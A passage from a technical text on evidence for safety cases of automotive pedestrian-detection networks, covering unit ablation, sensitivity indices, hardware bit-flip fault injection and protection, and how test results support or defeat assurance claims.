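| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect |

They also removed units in pairs, and some pairs reduced performance by more than the sum of their single ablations. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had recognised with either one removed alone, which an engineer would have had no reason to expect from the table.

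Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units so that the network learns to cope without them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can do so by copying the same information to several units. Ablating one unit at a time would then make none of them look important, although the network would still fail if all the copies were removed.

Testing all pairs is easy with 20 units, which form 190 pairs. The pedestrian study used a much larger network, SqueezeNet. The version that other researchers use for fault studies has 3,944 feature maps, which form 7,775,596 pairs. At five seconds per run of the test set, testing the pairs alone would take 450 days.

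Removing units cumulatively takes less computation. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing as many random units had almost no effect. This greedy search can still miss exact copies, because removing either $a$ or $b$ alone never reduces accuracy enough for the search to choose it.

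Removing units in random order scores copies more fairly. The engineer removes all the units one at a time and records how much performance drops at each removal. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ goes last is assigned the full drop, so averaged over many random orders, each gets half. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Estimating it takes many more runs than single ablation, but far fewer than testing every possible combination.

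Meyes and colleagues tried another shortcut on VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers, by removing groups of filters with similar weights. In some layers, removing 25% of the filters did much more damage than removing 10%. In one deep layer it made almost no difference, which they took as a sign that other filters hold the same information. For a safety case, grouping maps whose activations rise and fall together on the test images would be better, because filters with different weights can still do the same job.

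### How stable is the order?

A ranking can put parts in order even when the data cannot distinguish their effects. Suppose removing one map makes the detector miss 12 more of 1,000 pedestrians and removing another makes it miss 9 more. If the two maps affect different people, the standard error of the difference of 3 is about $\sqrt{12+9}\approx 4.6$, so the order could easily be due to chance. At the same rates of additional misses, the engineer would need more than 9,000 pedestrians for the difference to exceed twice its standard error.

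Resampling the test results shows how far each map's rank might move. For every ablation, the engineer stores which of the test pedestrians the detector found. The engineer then draws a new sample from all the test pedestrians, with replacement, and ranks the maps again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times without rerunning the network. The engineer should draw whole recordings instead of single frames, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. This gives each map a range of ranks, such as 3rd to 41st.

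A correlation between two complete rankings can be misleading in a large network. Most of the 3,944 maps may have almost no effect when removed, in which case their order is mostly noise. That noise lowers the correlation even if both rankings put the same 50 important maps at the top. If the safety case depends on the top of the list, the engineer should report how many maps the two top-50 lists share. Two lists of 50 maps chosen at random would share fewer than one on average.

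An assessor would also want to see how the rankings change with the replacement value and with conditions such as day and night. A map that ranks 5th when replaced with zero and 2,000th when replaced with its mean may be one of the constant units described above. Large differences between the day and night rankings may be real, in which case the safety case needs both.

Retraining invalidates the ranking, because channel 72 of the new network may be unrelated to channel 72 of the old one. The roles that units play may be more stable than which units play them. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trained a robot controller from scratch five times and each time removed ten groups of neurons from one layer, one group at a time. They sorted the groups into six types according to how their removal changed the robot's movements. Every type occurred in at least four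 of the five training runs. However, the types overlapped considerably, and no single removal destroyed the robot's ability to perform an action.

### Varying parameters instead of removing them

Removal is a drastic test. An engineer may also want to know how much a small error in each weight matters, for instance before rounding the weights to save memory. Variance-based sensitivity analysis addresses this, and its best-known measure is the Sobol total index. For parameter $x_i$ it is

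$$S_{T,i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The numerator is the variance in the output $y$ that $x_i$ causes when all other parameters $x_{\sim i}$ are fixed, averaged over their possible values. It therefore includes effects that $x_i$ has only in combination with other parameters.

Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, propose an alternative that calculates with ranges, as the verification tools for perturbation tests do. They give every parameter a range and calculate the range of the output. Then they cut the range of one parameter into $N$ slices and recalculate the output range for each slice:

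$$S_i = 1-\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{i,n}\,h_{i,n}}{w_i\,h}$$

Here $w_i$ is the width of the parameter's range and $h$ is the width of the output range, while $w_{i,n}$ and $h_{i,n}$ are the corresponding widths for slice $n$. The index is close to 1 if knowing the parameter more precisely narrows the output range a lot, and 0 if it doesn't narrow it at all.

The two measures use different scales. For $y=3a+b$, with both parameters between −1 and 1, the output range is 8 wide. Within a very fine slice of $a$, the output varies only with $b$ and its range is 2 wide, so $S_a = 1-2/8 = 0.75$. Likewise, $S_b = 0.25$. If all values are equally likely, the Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Variance grows with the square of the coefficient, so Sobol indices make important parameters stand out more.

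The interval index and the Sobol total index both detect redundancy that single ablation misses. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently between 0 and 1 and the output is $\max(a,b)$, each variable has an interval index of 0.5 and a Sobol total index of 0.6.

Ochnio and de Angelis compared the methods on a network with five hidden units and 16 parameters that approximates a cubic curve. They let every parameter vary by ±1 and calculated the indices at 31 inputs between −2 and 4. The three parameters with the highest peak indices were the same under both methods.

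| Parameter | Interval index | Sobol total index |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of unit 2 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Input weight of unit 5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Input weight of unit 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Bias of unit 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Input weight of unit 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Below that, the two rankings differ. The input weight of unit 4 ranks fourth by the Sobol index but joint seventh by the interval index. The interval method took about 300 seconds and the Sobol method about 600.

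They also added a sixth unit that computes $20\max(0,\,t-9)$ for input $t$. It outputs zero over the tested range, and both methods correctly gave its parameters an index of zero. But at $t=10$ it would add 20 to the output. Similarly, a ranking based on daylight images may place a feature map last even though it dominates the output at night.

The method is far from usable on camera networks. SqueezeNet has about 1.2 million weights, so 50 slices per weight would require some 60 million range calculations for each image. The ranges would probably also not be exact for vision networks. Ochnio and de Angelis argue that the ranges stay exact because no parameter appears twice in the network's formula, and that this remains true with more layers. That holds for their small network, but a convolutional filter uses the same weight at every position in the image, and a unit in an early layer reaches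 the output by many routes. The calculated ranges would then be too wide, and the ranking could change.

### What a ranking can support about learned behaviour

A large drop in performance after ablation is good evidence that the detector, in its present form and on these images, uses the unit, but it does not show what the unit represents. If removing the pedestrian study's supposed leg map lowered pedestrian recall by 12 points, the engineer would know that the map matters, but it could still be a texture detector. The claim "this detector relies on legs" also needs evidence that the map responds specifically to legs.

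A small loss is harder to interpret because the unit may be useless, other units may duplicate it, or the test images may never require it. An engineer who wants to claim that the detector doesn't rely on legs would have to show that it still finds pedestrians when all leg-related maps are removed together. As a control, removing the same number of random maps from the same layers would show how much loss to expect from removing that many maps of any kind.

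A part can also be important to the present network without being necessary for the task. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from each of VGG-19's two most important layers over several rounds, retraining after each, until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. The network still came within 4 points of its original accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. When they penalised selectivity during training, they found that networks do not need it and sometimes perform better without it.

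Their warning about redundancy matters more than that objection in a safety case, which concerns one trained network with fixed weights. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also warns against the intuitive appeal of explaining a network through single neurons. The claim "Unit 115 detects beds" is easy to understand and to illustrate with nine well-chosen photographs, but the rest of the network also detects beds, and removing the unit left most bedrooms unaffected.

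Ablation is therefore most useful as a source of counter-evidence. If removing one feature map out of thousands lowers pedestrian recall by 12 points, the developer has found a dependence worth testing separately. The developer learns little about how the detector recognises people when no single removal lowers recall by more than half a point.

### When a unit really fails

Radiation and electrical faults can switch off a leg map during operation, as ablation does in a test, by flipping a bit in memory or in a calculation. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for such faults, requires protection against them. Duplicating the whole computation would roughly double the computing resources needed, but engineers can use the ranking to find the parts where protection prevents the most errors.

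However, the ranking has to be based on the right kind of damage. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the digits. If the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.5 flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the next exponent bit flips from 1 to 0 instead, the weight becomes about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which effectively removes it.

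Removing a unit is usually harmless, but a fault that produces an enormous value is not. In three image classifiers, *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) attributes at least 99.5% of the wrong answers after a flipped weight bit to the highest exponent bit, which can make a weight enormous when flipped. An ablation ranking based on setting units to zero would therefore measure mostly the wrong fault. Engineers instead use fault injection, in which they deliberately flip bits or insert wrong values and record the effect on the output.

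Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, used fault injection to rank feature maps. They define the vulnerability of a map as

$$V_{\text{map}} = P(\text{origin})\times P(\text{propagation})$$

The origin probability is the chance that an error occurs in this map, taken to be the map's share of all multiply-and-add operations. The propagation probability is the share of injected errors that make the network misclassify the image. The main memory is assumed to have its own protection, so that errors come from the calculations and each corrupts a single value.

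For example, a large map might account for 4% of the operations, with 1% of injected errors changing the answer, which gives it a vulnerability of 0.04%. A small map might account for 0.5% of the operations, with 5% of injected errors changing the answer, which gives it a vulnerability of 0.025%. The large map accounts for more changed answers overall, although a single error in the small map is five times as likely to change the answer.

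Changed answers are rare, so estimating the propagation probability takes many injections. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also measured the average change in the network's loss, the error measure used in training, because the loss changes even if the final answer stays the same. For ResNet-50, 256 injections per map gave nearly the same ranking as 2,048. The larger campaign took 35.5 hours on one graphics processor. Estimates made without any injections took less computation but were much less accurate.

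HarDNN's check of its ranking is a good example for a safety case to follow. The paper estimated the vulnerability of feature maps on 80% of the images and tested the predicted benefit of protection on the other 20%, where the results closely matched the predictions. On average, the most vulnerable 30% of maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs. In SqueezeNet, duplicating enough maps to cover 90% of the errors required less than 30% extra computation. The claim that HarDNN makes SqueezeNet ten times more resilient rests on this coverage, which leaves one error in ten uncovered. Duplication only detects an error when the two copies disagree, and the vehicle must still react safely.

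Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the ranking hardly depends on whether they inject random values or flip single bits. For SqueezeNet, the average difference between the two results is 0.00008. This is small in absolute terms, but a typical map's share of the total vulnerability is only 1/3,944, or about 0.00025. If the average is per map, which is unclear from the paper, the difference is about 30% of a typical share. For AlexNet, the same calculation gives 3%.

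A developer might also get more protection for the same computing time by sorting maps by propagation probability. Duplicating the large map from the example adds 4% to the computation and covers 0.04%, while duplicating eight small maps adds the same amount and covers 0.2%. The chance of an error and the computation added by duplication are both proportional to the number of operations, so the benefit per added operation depends only on the propagation probability. Mahmoud and colleagues describe sorting by total vulnerability, which would choose the large map first.

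### Catching impossible activations

The most harmful bit flips produce enormous values, so a vehicle can check for them. Geissler and colleagues, most of them at Intel, ran 143,000 training images through each network and recorded the highest activation at many points to use as limits. In ResNet-50 these limits lay between 1 and 45. Additional layers compare every activation with its limit while the network runs. A value above the limit indicates a fault, and the layer replaces it.

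This method, activation-range supervision, is part of a structured safety argument with goals for detecting faults, limiting their effect and reducing their severity. The evidence for detection comes from experiments that each injected 10,000 faults and were repeated ten times. Recall here is the share of harmful faults that exceed a limit, and precision is the share of alarms, excluding those from outright numerical errors, in which the answer was wrong.

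| Network | Recall, weight faults | Precision, weight faults | Recall, activation faults | Precision, activation faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.980 |
| VGG-16 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.820 |
| AlexNet | 0.989 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 0.913 |

Setting excessive values to zero, a simple method, was among the best at limiting the effect of faults. With ten faults per image in the critical bits, the unprotected networks gave wrong answers for at least 50% of images after weight faults and at least 32% after activation faults. Zeroing reduced these rates to about 1% or less and below 0.5%, respectively. The protection layer in effect replaces a dangerous corruption with an ablation, which works because these networks tolerate losing a few values, as ablation studies had already suggested.

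Geissler and colleagues combine detection and mitigation in a formula for the probability of a loss:

$$P_{\text{loss}}=P_{\text{failure}}\big[(1-P_{\text{detection}})+(1-P_{\text{mitigation}})\big]$$

If both probabilities are 0.99, 2% of faults still lead to a loss. The formula is best understood as a cautious upper estimate, because when both probabilities are zero it gives twice the probability of a fault, which is impossible. It also requires the hardware's actual fault rate, which the injection experiments do not measure.

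Unusual but real scenes in the operational design domain may produce activations that no training image did, and the supervision would then delete correct information. Geissler and colleagues checked that no fault-free test image exceeded a limit. But zero false alarms in 1,000 images are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. At 30 images per second, that could mean one false alarm every 11 seconds. A safety case would need a far longer fault-free test on images from the vehicle's own cameras.

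How well the method works also depends on the number format. Many vehicle computers use 8-bit integers scaled to the range of activations seen in normal operation. A corrupted value then cannot fall far outside that range, so a limit on activations catches few errors. HarDNN's duplicated maps would still detect the corrupted value, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested the 8-bit format.

To assess severity, Geissler and colleagues used a classifier for traffic-camera images. They counted an error as critical if the classifier mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car or for background. After weight faults, pedestrian-to-car confusions made up about a fifth of all critical errors, and zeroing prevented more than 99% of them. They treated errors in the opposite direction as harmless because such errors make a vehicle more cautious. This is too generous for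 an automated car, which can brake suddenly for an object that isn't there.

### Missed and ghost objects after a single bit flip

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a fault in an object detector can create or remove many boxes at once. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, injected 50,000 single bit flips each into the weights and activations of three detectors. They found that average precision, the usual accuracy measure, can exaggerate or hide the harm.

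For example, suppose a detector finds the one pedestrian in each of 100 images with a confidence of 0.9, and a fault adds 100 ghost boxes to one of the images. Average precision ranks all boxes by confidence. If the ghosts have a confidence of 0.99, they come first and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.5, even though the fault affects only one image. If they have a confidence of 0.3, they come last and the score stays at 1.0.

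Flipped weight bits cut YOLOv3's average precision on street images from the KITTI collection from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only 3.2% of the images had corrupted results. By contrast, activation faults in Faster R-CNN changed its average precision on KITTI by less than 0.1 points, but 0.7% of images had corrupted results, and these images lost a third of their correct detections on average.

Qutub and colleagues propose counting corrupted images instead. They count an image as silently corrupted if the fault changes the number of missed or false detections without producing a detectable invalid number. By this measure, a single bit flip in an activation corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and a single bit flip in a weight corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%.

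Because the measure compares only counts, an image passes even if a fault makes the detector miss one pedestrian and find another whom it had previously missed. A safety case should compare the detections themselves. The rate also does not measure severity, which varied greatly between the detectors. In corrupted images, activation faults caused YOLOv3 to produce an average of 333 extra boxes on everyday photographs, while Faster R-CNN produced no extra boxes but lost between 25% and 33% of its correct detections.

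A fault that lasts for a single frame may do little harm, because tracking software can bridge the gap, but a permanent fault can cause errors in many consecutive frames. Qutub and colleagues fixed one exponent bit at 1 throughout a street video of 126 frames, about four seconds, and repeated this with 1,000 different bits each for weights and activations. They counted a ghost object as persistent if it was present in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or roughly half a second. After rescaling to all 32 bits, 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of activation faults created a persistent ghost. When the highest exponent bit of a weight was stuck, the probability was 96%, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. These figures come from one detector and one short video, but the highest exponent bit is clearly the one to protect.

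A ranking of bits can therefore be more useful to a hardware designer than a ranking of feature maps, and the two can be combined. *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a chip that recalculates the most sensitive neurons on a separate, more reliable unit and duplicates circuits only for the most important bits. Full triple redundancy, in which three circuits calculate the same result and the majority output is used, would use far more chip area and power.

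Their chip loads the list of important neurons at run time because the list differs between networks. A developer who updates a detector's weights must therefore repeat the fault injection before relying on the old protection plan. With 256 injections per map instead of 2,048, this would take four to five hours for a network like ResNet-50, which is short enough to do for every release.

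## How a sensitivity result supports or weakens a safety claim

A heatmap, an ablation ranking or a curve of recall against haze becomes evidence when an engineer links it to a claim, and so asserts that a result measured on a limited set of images is informative about the detector's behaviour on the road. In the formula by Burton and colleagues, reaching a measurement target implies that the component keeps its guarantees often enough. The formula makes it easier to see where the engineer's assertion can fail.

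### The contract behind a test result

They treat the assumptions $A$ and the guarantees $G$ as a contract. In its strictest form, the contract for a trained model $M$ reads

$$\text{for every input } i \text{ that satisfies } A:\quad G(i,M(i)) \text{ holds}$$

Testers can refute a safety claim by finding an input that satisfies its assumptions but breaks one of its guarantees. Adversarial attacks search for such inputs among tiny pixel changes, and OccRob searches among positions of an occluding rectangle. However, an image with a black rectangle hovering in front of a pedestrian arguably doesn't satisfy the assumptions, in which case it isn't a counterexample.

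No camera network meets the strict contract, so Burton and colleagues weaken it to require that the model meet its guarantees with at least a given probability. A single missed pedestrian then no longer refutes the claim. If there are several tests, the network must reach the target for each one, and passing all of them must imply that the guarantees hold with at least the required probability.

Read literally, the published formula requires only that some suitable sample exist, so an engineer could keep drawing test sets until the network passes one. The formula makes sense only if the engineer chooses the sample and the target beforehand and argues that the implication holds for that sample.

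It also doesn't specify how often each input occurs. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) weights every input by its frequency in the operational design domain. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for street traffic, and an ordinary test set gives every image the same weight. Burton and Herd call the possible difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap.

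### Four questions about the implication

Burton and colleagues name four things that an engineer must show before a pass can support the contract:

- The sample can reveal the faults that would break the contract.
- The measured value is relevant, meaning that it correlates with how well the component keeps its guarantees.
- The sample represents the permitted inputs.
- The result extrapolates to untested inputs, even if nobody knows what causes the remaining failures.

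Burton and colleagues applied this list to a verification method by Huang and colleagues, which exhaustively searches the region around an image for a change that alters the network's answer. The method looks for a clearly defined fault, and its result is sound within that region. But the link between the region's size and the contract was unclear, the result depended on which images were chosen, and Burton and colleagues saw no clear way to extrapolate the result.

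The table applies the same questions to the three kinds of sensitivity analysis.

| Question | Perturbation test | Occlusion test | Unit ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it find the fault? | Yes, if a listed disturbance triggers it. A dependence on the kerb will probably go unnoticed. | It finds a dependence on one area, but not if either of two areas is enough. | It finds a dependence on one unit, but not if another unit duplicates it. |
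| Is the measurement relevant? | Missed detections are relevant. Average loss of confidence is only loosely related to them. | Only if the patch affects the network as a real obstacle would. | Yes, for hardware faults that silence a unit. For claims about pedestrians, the link is indirect. |
| Is the sample representative? | Both the images and the strengths of the disturbances must match the domain. | The images must match the domain, and so must the size, shape and position of the patch. | A unit that matters only at night looks useless on daytime images. |
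| Does the result extrapolate? | Perhaps to strengths between those tested, but not to new disturbances. | Perhaps to people of similar size and posture, but not to other kinds of obstacle. | Only to the same weights and similar scenes. Retraining invalidates it. |

Extrapolation is the hardest of the four. Dong, Huang and colleagues propose a method for image classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate what share of the inputs near an image the network gets wrong, rather than whether any harmful change exists there. They then combine these shares with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, to get the probability of misclassifying a random input.

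A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the profile matters:

| Condition | Share of driving | Inputs misclassified | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Dusk | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |

The total is 0.37%, and more than half of it comes from fog. A test set split equally among the three conditions would give an error rate of 3.7%, ten times as high. If fog makes up 4% of driving and clear days 88%, the total rises to 0.57%.

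This matters for test sets that engineers make difficult on purpose. Paterson and colleagues recommend that verification data over-represent realistic but problematic cases. The engineer then has to correct the average for this over-representation before using it to estimate the failure rate on the road. An engineer can hardly answer the first and third questions equally well with one set of images.

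Dong and colleagues tried their approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, among others. For a pedestrian detector, an engineer would need a profile of street images, which vary in far more ways than the three rows above cover.

### Where the toolkit attaches its metrics

The developers of the fortiss toolkit, which the retina and tunnel projects used, drew a GSN diagram to show where its measurements belong. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, start from the goal that the network functions correctly and divide it by phases of the product's life. In shortened form, the diagram looks like this:

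- Goal: the neural network functions correctly, assuming no software or hardware faults.
  - Data preparation: the labels are correct and the data cover all operating scenarios. Evidence: a metric for covered combinations of conditions, and generated test cases that fill the gaps.
  - Training and validation: the network is correct often enough in each operating scenario, and engineers understand its decisions. Evidence for the understanding: interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity.
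  - Testing and generalisation: the network copes with known disturbances and satisfies formally specified properties. Evidence: the usual performance measures, the perturbation loss metric and formal verification.
  - Operation: the vehicle raises a warning when a decision has no similar case in the training data. Evidence: a monitor that compares patterns of internal activations.

The occlusion metrics support a goal about understanding, which is separate from the goal about correctness. This placement is sensible because a heatmap that lies on the pedestrian's body doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector misses. The diagram has no place for fault-injection results because working hardware is one of its assumptions. Those results belong in a separate argument that justifies this assumption.

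Cheng and colleagues present the diagram as a basis for extension and say it may be incomplete. An assessor would most want it to include a reason why a particular value of each metric is good enough. In the paper's traffic-sign example, haze and fog barely reduced the score of the correct class, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the network is robust to both. But the numbers and the diagram would be the same if the artificial haze were too faint to matter.

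One of their examples does not need extrapolation. A small network chooses which of up to ten detected vehicles the car should follow on a motorway. If the camera has found only eight vehicles, the network must not choose the empty ninth or tenth slot. The toolkit proved this property within seconds for all inputs in the specified range. The proof is feasible because the inputs are a few box coordinates instead of millions of pixels. It does not rule out that the network chooses the wrong vehicle among the eight.

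AMLAS, the method for assuring machine learning that Paterson and colleagues describe, covers the surrounding claims in more detail. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with an argument pattern in GSN, with blanks for the details of the project. In the verification pattern, a developer who cites a passed test must also argue that the test data can verify what the requirement intends, that the test platform sufficiently resembles the operational one, and that verification was independent of development. For a proof, the formal property must express the requirement properly, and the mathematical model must represent both the network and its environment.

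The running example is a stop sign detector. The engineer adds fog until the detector no longer meets its accuracy requirement, then argues that fog in normal operation stays below that level. A heatmap would instead fit under the pattern's claim about the test data. If it shows that the detector relies on the upper edge of the sign, the test data need to include signs with that edge hidden by a branch.

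### Confidence arguments and assurance claim points

Putting all these supporting reasons into the main argument would make it unreadable, so Hawkins and colleagues proposed separate safety and confidence arguments in 2011. The safety argument links claims to evidence, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting those links. A small black square in the diagram, called an assurance claim point, marks each place where a confidence argument belongs.

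Such a point can concern context, evidence or inference. In the small safety case for a pedestrian detector, the definition of "C% of the body" is context, and the engineer must explain whether it refers to height or surface area. The test result is evidence, and the engineer must show that the labels were correct and that the tested network is the one in the car. The step from the three sub-claims to the top claim is an inference, which would not hold if, for example, boxes were misplaced.

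For each link in the argument, the engineer explains why it can be trusted, what doubts remain (safety engineers call these assurance deficits), and why those doubts are tolerable. For a haze test, a short confidence argument might read: "The artificial haze reduces contrast as much as real haze at a visibility of 100 metres, according to measurements on 50 pairs of photographs. It does not reproduce the glow around headlights. This is tolerable because the claim covers only daylight." An assessor can disagree with any of these sentences, which is much harder to do with a recall figure alone.

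Burton and colleagues include six assurance claim points in their pattern. Two concern the system around the network, namely whether the assumptions about the domain and the interfaces are valid and whether the performance requirements are strict enough. The other four cover the training process, the training data, the test data, and the test results. The questions about finding faults and representing the domain belong to the test data, and those about relevance and extrapolation belong to the results.

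Collecting more images resolves only some of the doubts about a sensitivity result. Burton and Herd explain this with the economist Sheila Dow's four-level scale of uncertainty. The lower two levels concern randomness and statistical confidence, the third concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid, and the fourth concerns whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in artificial haze. Testing another 9,000 pedestrians would narrow the margin of error from about 1.4 to 0.4 percentage points, but it would not reduce the doubt about whether artificial haze resembles real haze, or whether haze is the condition engineers should worry about.

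### Defeaters and counter-evidence

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make defeaters a central part of their *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false.

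Sensitivity analyses can produce both kinds, as these invented results show:

| Result | Kind of defeater | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds only 60% of photographed people behind parked cars | Rebutting | The claim that it finds partly hidden people |
| Covering the head usually prevents detection, and the test set contains hardly any hidden heads | Undercutting | The test set as evidence for that claim |
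| Covering empty road lowers the score as much as covering the legs | Undercutting | The occlusion test as evidence about legs |

The 2019 feature-map experiment produced undercutting counter-evidence, because it cast doubt on the test set without showing that the detector missed anyone.

A defeater can have defeaters of its own. Suppose recall drops from 95% to 60% when grey rectangles cover people's legs. The developer objects that the rectangles look unnatural. The assessor asks for control patches, which reduce recall by only one percentage point. This largely rebuts the objection, so the developer has to deal with the original result. The developer could retrain the network or narrow the claim, for example to roads without parked cars. Burton and Herd also suggest negotiating with the engineers responsible for the whole system, who may be able to add a second sensor and relax the requirement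 on the camera network.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters by writing a counter-case intended to refute the claim. One way to score the outcome is Baconian probability, which counts how many of the identified doubts the engineers have eliminated, such as five out of eight. The score is easy to understand, but it gives a typing error in a table the same weight as a possible failure to detect children. It can also improve if the team thinks of fewer doubts.

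Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating confidence from defeaters as an open research topic. They expect engineers in many cases to address each doubt until they judge it insignificant.

### How much does a pass change?

Bayes' theorem makes the question about finding faults more precise. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% probability that a detector fails badly when people's legs are hidden. An occlusion test flags a network with this fault 80% of the time, but also flags a sound network 10% of the time. If $F$ stands for the fault, its probability after a pass is

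$$P(F\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.9}=\frac{0.04}{0.76}\approx0.05$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 networks, 200 are faulty. The test flags 160 of the faulty networks and 80 of the sound ones. Of the 760 networks that pass, 40 (about 5%) are faulty, compared with 160 (67%) of the 240 that fail.

Now suppose the test has only half the power and flags 40% of the faulty networks.

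| | Test finds 80% of faults | Test finds 40% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fault before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a pass | 5% | 14% |
| After a failure | 67% | 50% |

A pass on the weaker test leaves almost three times as much doubt. The test report may look the same in both cases, because the result doesn't show the test's power.

Control patches make a failed test more convincing but have little effect on the evidence from a pass. If they halve the false alarm rate from 10% to 5%, the probability of a fault after a failed test rises from 67% to 80%, while the probability after a pass stays at about 5%. To make a pass more convincing, the engineer has to catch more of the faulty networks, for instance by adding masks that cover more body parts or by using more realistic obstacles.

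Engineers can estimate the test's power by planting the fault. They could train 20 detectors on images in which every pedestrian's head is hidden, so that the detectors have to rely on other parts of the body, and count how many the test flags. If it flags 16, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Across that interval, the probability of a fault after a pass would range from about 2% to 11%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Burton and colleagues mention mutation testing, the established version of this idea in software engineering, as a way to understand a technique's limits.

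A pass is weaker evidence if the developer was free to choose the patch size. Suppose a developer tries three versions of the test and reports only one that the network passes. If a faulty network's results on the three versions are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one, compared with 20% for a single version. The probability of a fault after the reported pass is then 11% instead of 5%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the developer ran.

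The starting value of 20% is also a judgement. An assessor who starts at 50% ends at 18% after the same pass with the stronger test. The calculation doesn't settle which starting value is right, but it shows that the two assessors disagree about the network's history and not about the test.

### Combining several results

Passing a second test would reduce the 5% to about 1%, provided the two tests miss faults independently. If both tests miss exactly the same faults and agree on every sound network, passing the second adds no evidence. Every method of combining evidence has this problem.

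Dempster-Shafer theory allows engineers to leave part of their belief uncommitted. For each result, they assign the same three values as in the cone detector's safety argument: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. Dempster's rule then combines two results:

$$b=\frac{b_1b_2+b_1u_2+u_1b_2}{1-K}\qquad d=\frac{d_1d_2+d_1u_2+u_1d_2}{1-K}\qquad u=\frac{u_1u_2}{1-K}$$

$K=b_1d_2+d_1b_2$ measures how much the results contradict each other. Suppose a perturbation test gives a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3, and an occlusion test gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Then $K$ is 0.17, and the combined belief, disbelief and uncertainty are 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11.

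If the engineer enters the perturbation test twice by mistake, belief in the claim rises from 0.6 to 0.82 without any new evidence. Treating two tests on the same images with the same labels as independent evidence is nearly the same mistake.

Another difficulty is that Dempster's rule can reduce uncertainty when tests contradict each other. Suppose one test supports the claim with a belief of 0.9, another opposes it with a disbelief of 0.9, and each leaves 0.1 uncertain. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a disbelief of 0.47 each and an uncertainty of 0.05, about half that of either test alone. Yager's rule avoids this by adding the contradiction to the uncertainty, which then becomes 0.82.

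The cone detector's values come from subjective logic, which calculates them from counts. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, belief is $r/(r+s+2)$, disbelief is $s/(r+s+2)$, and uncertainty is the remainder.

If a detector finds 90 of 100 people with masked legs, belief is 0.88, disbelief is 0.10 and uncertainty is 0.02. An engineer who only half trusts grey masks as a substitute for real obstacles can move half of the belief and half of the disbelief to uncertainty. This gives 0.44, 0.05 and 0.51, which better reflects what the test shows about people behind parked cars. To combine independent tests of the same kind, the engineer can add up their successes and failures.

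A high belief calculated from counts can be misleading if the claim is about minimum performance. The cone detector found about 96% of the cones in the test, which gave a belief of about 0.96. That is a reasonable degree of belief that it will find the next cone, if the next cone resembles those in the test. But the same result is strong evidence against the claim that the detector finds at least 99% of cones.

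Burton and Herd point out that all the quantitative methods depend on someone providing reliable confidence values. In the masked-leg example, the decision to trust the masks by half changed the belief far more than another hundred images could have. The engineer has to justify that decision in writing, and so still needs a confidence argument.

### When the logic has a gap

Even reliable numbers don't support a safety claim if the claim doesn't follow from them. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) showed this with a detector that draws its boxes too small. A car that steers around such a box without keeping extra distance can hit the part of the pedestrian that sticks out of it.

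Their remedy is to enlarge every box. On the training images, they measure how much each box would have to grow to cover the hand-drawn box, and then use the largest factors. In their example, every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. The argument for this remedy seems convincing:

- On the training images, the enlarged box always covers the hand-drawn box.
- The training images faithfully represent the operational design domain.
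- Therefore, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian in operation.

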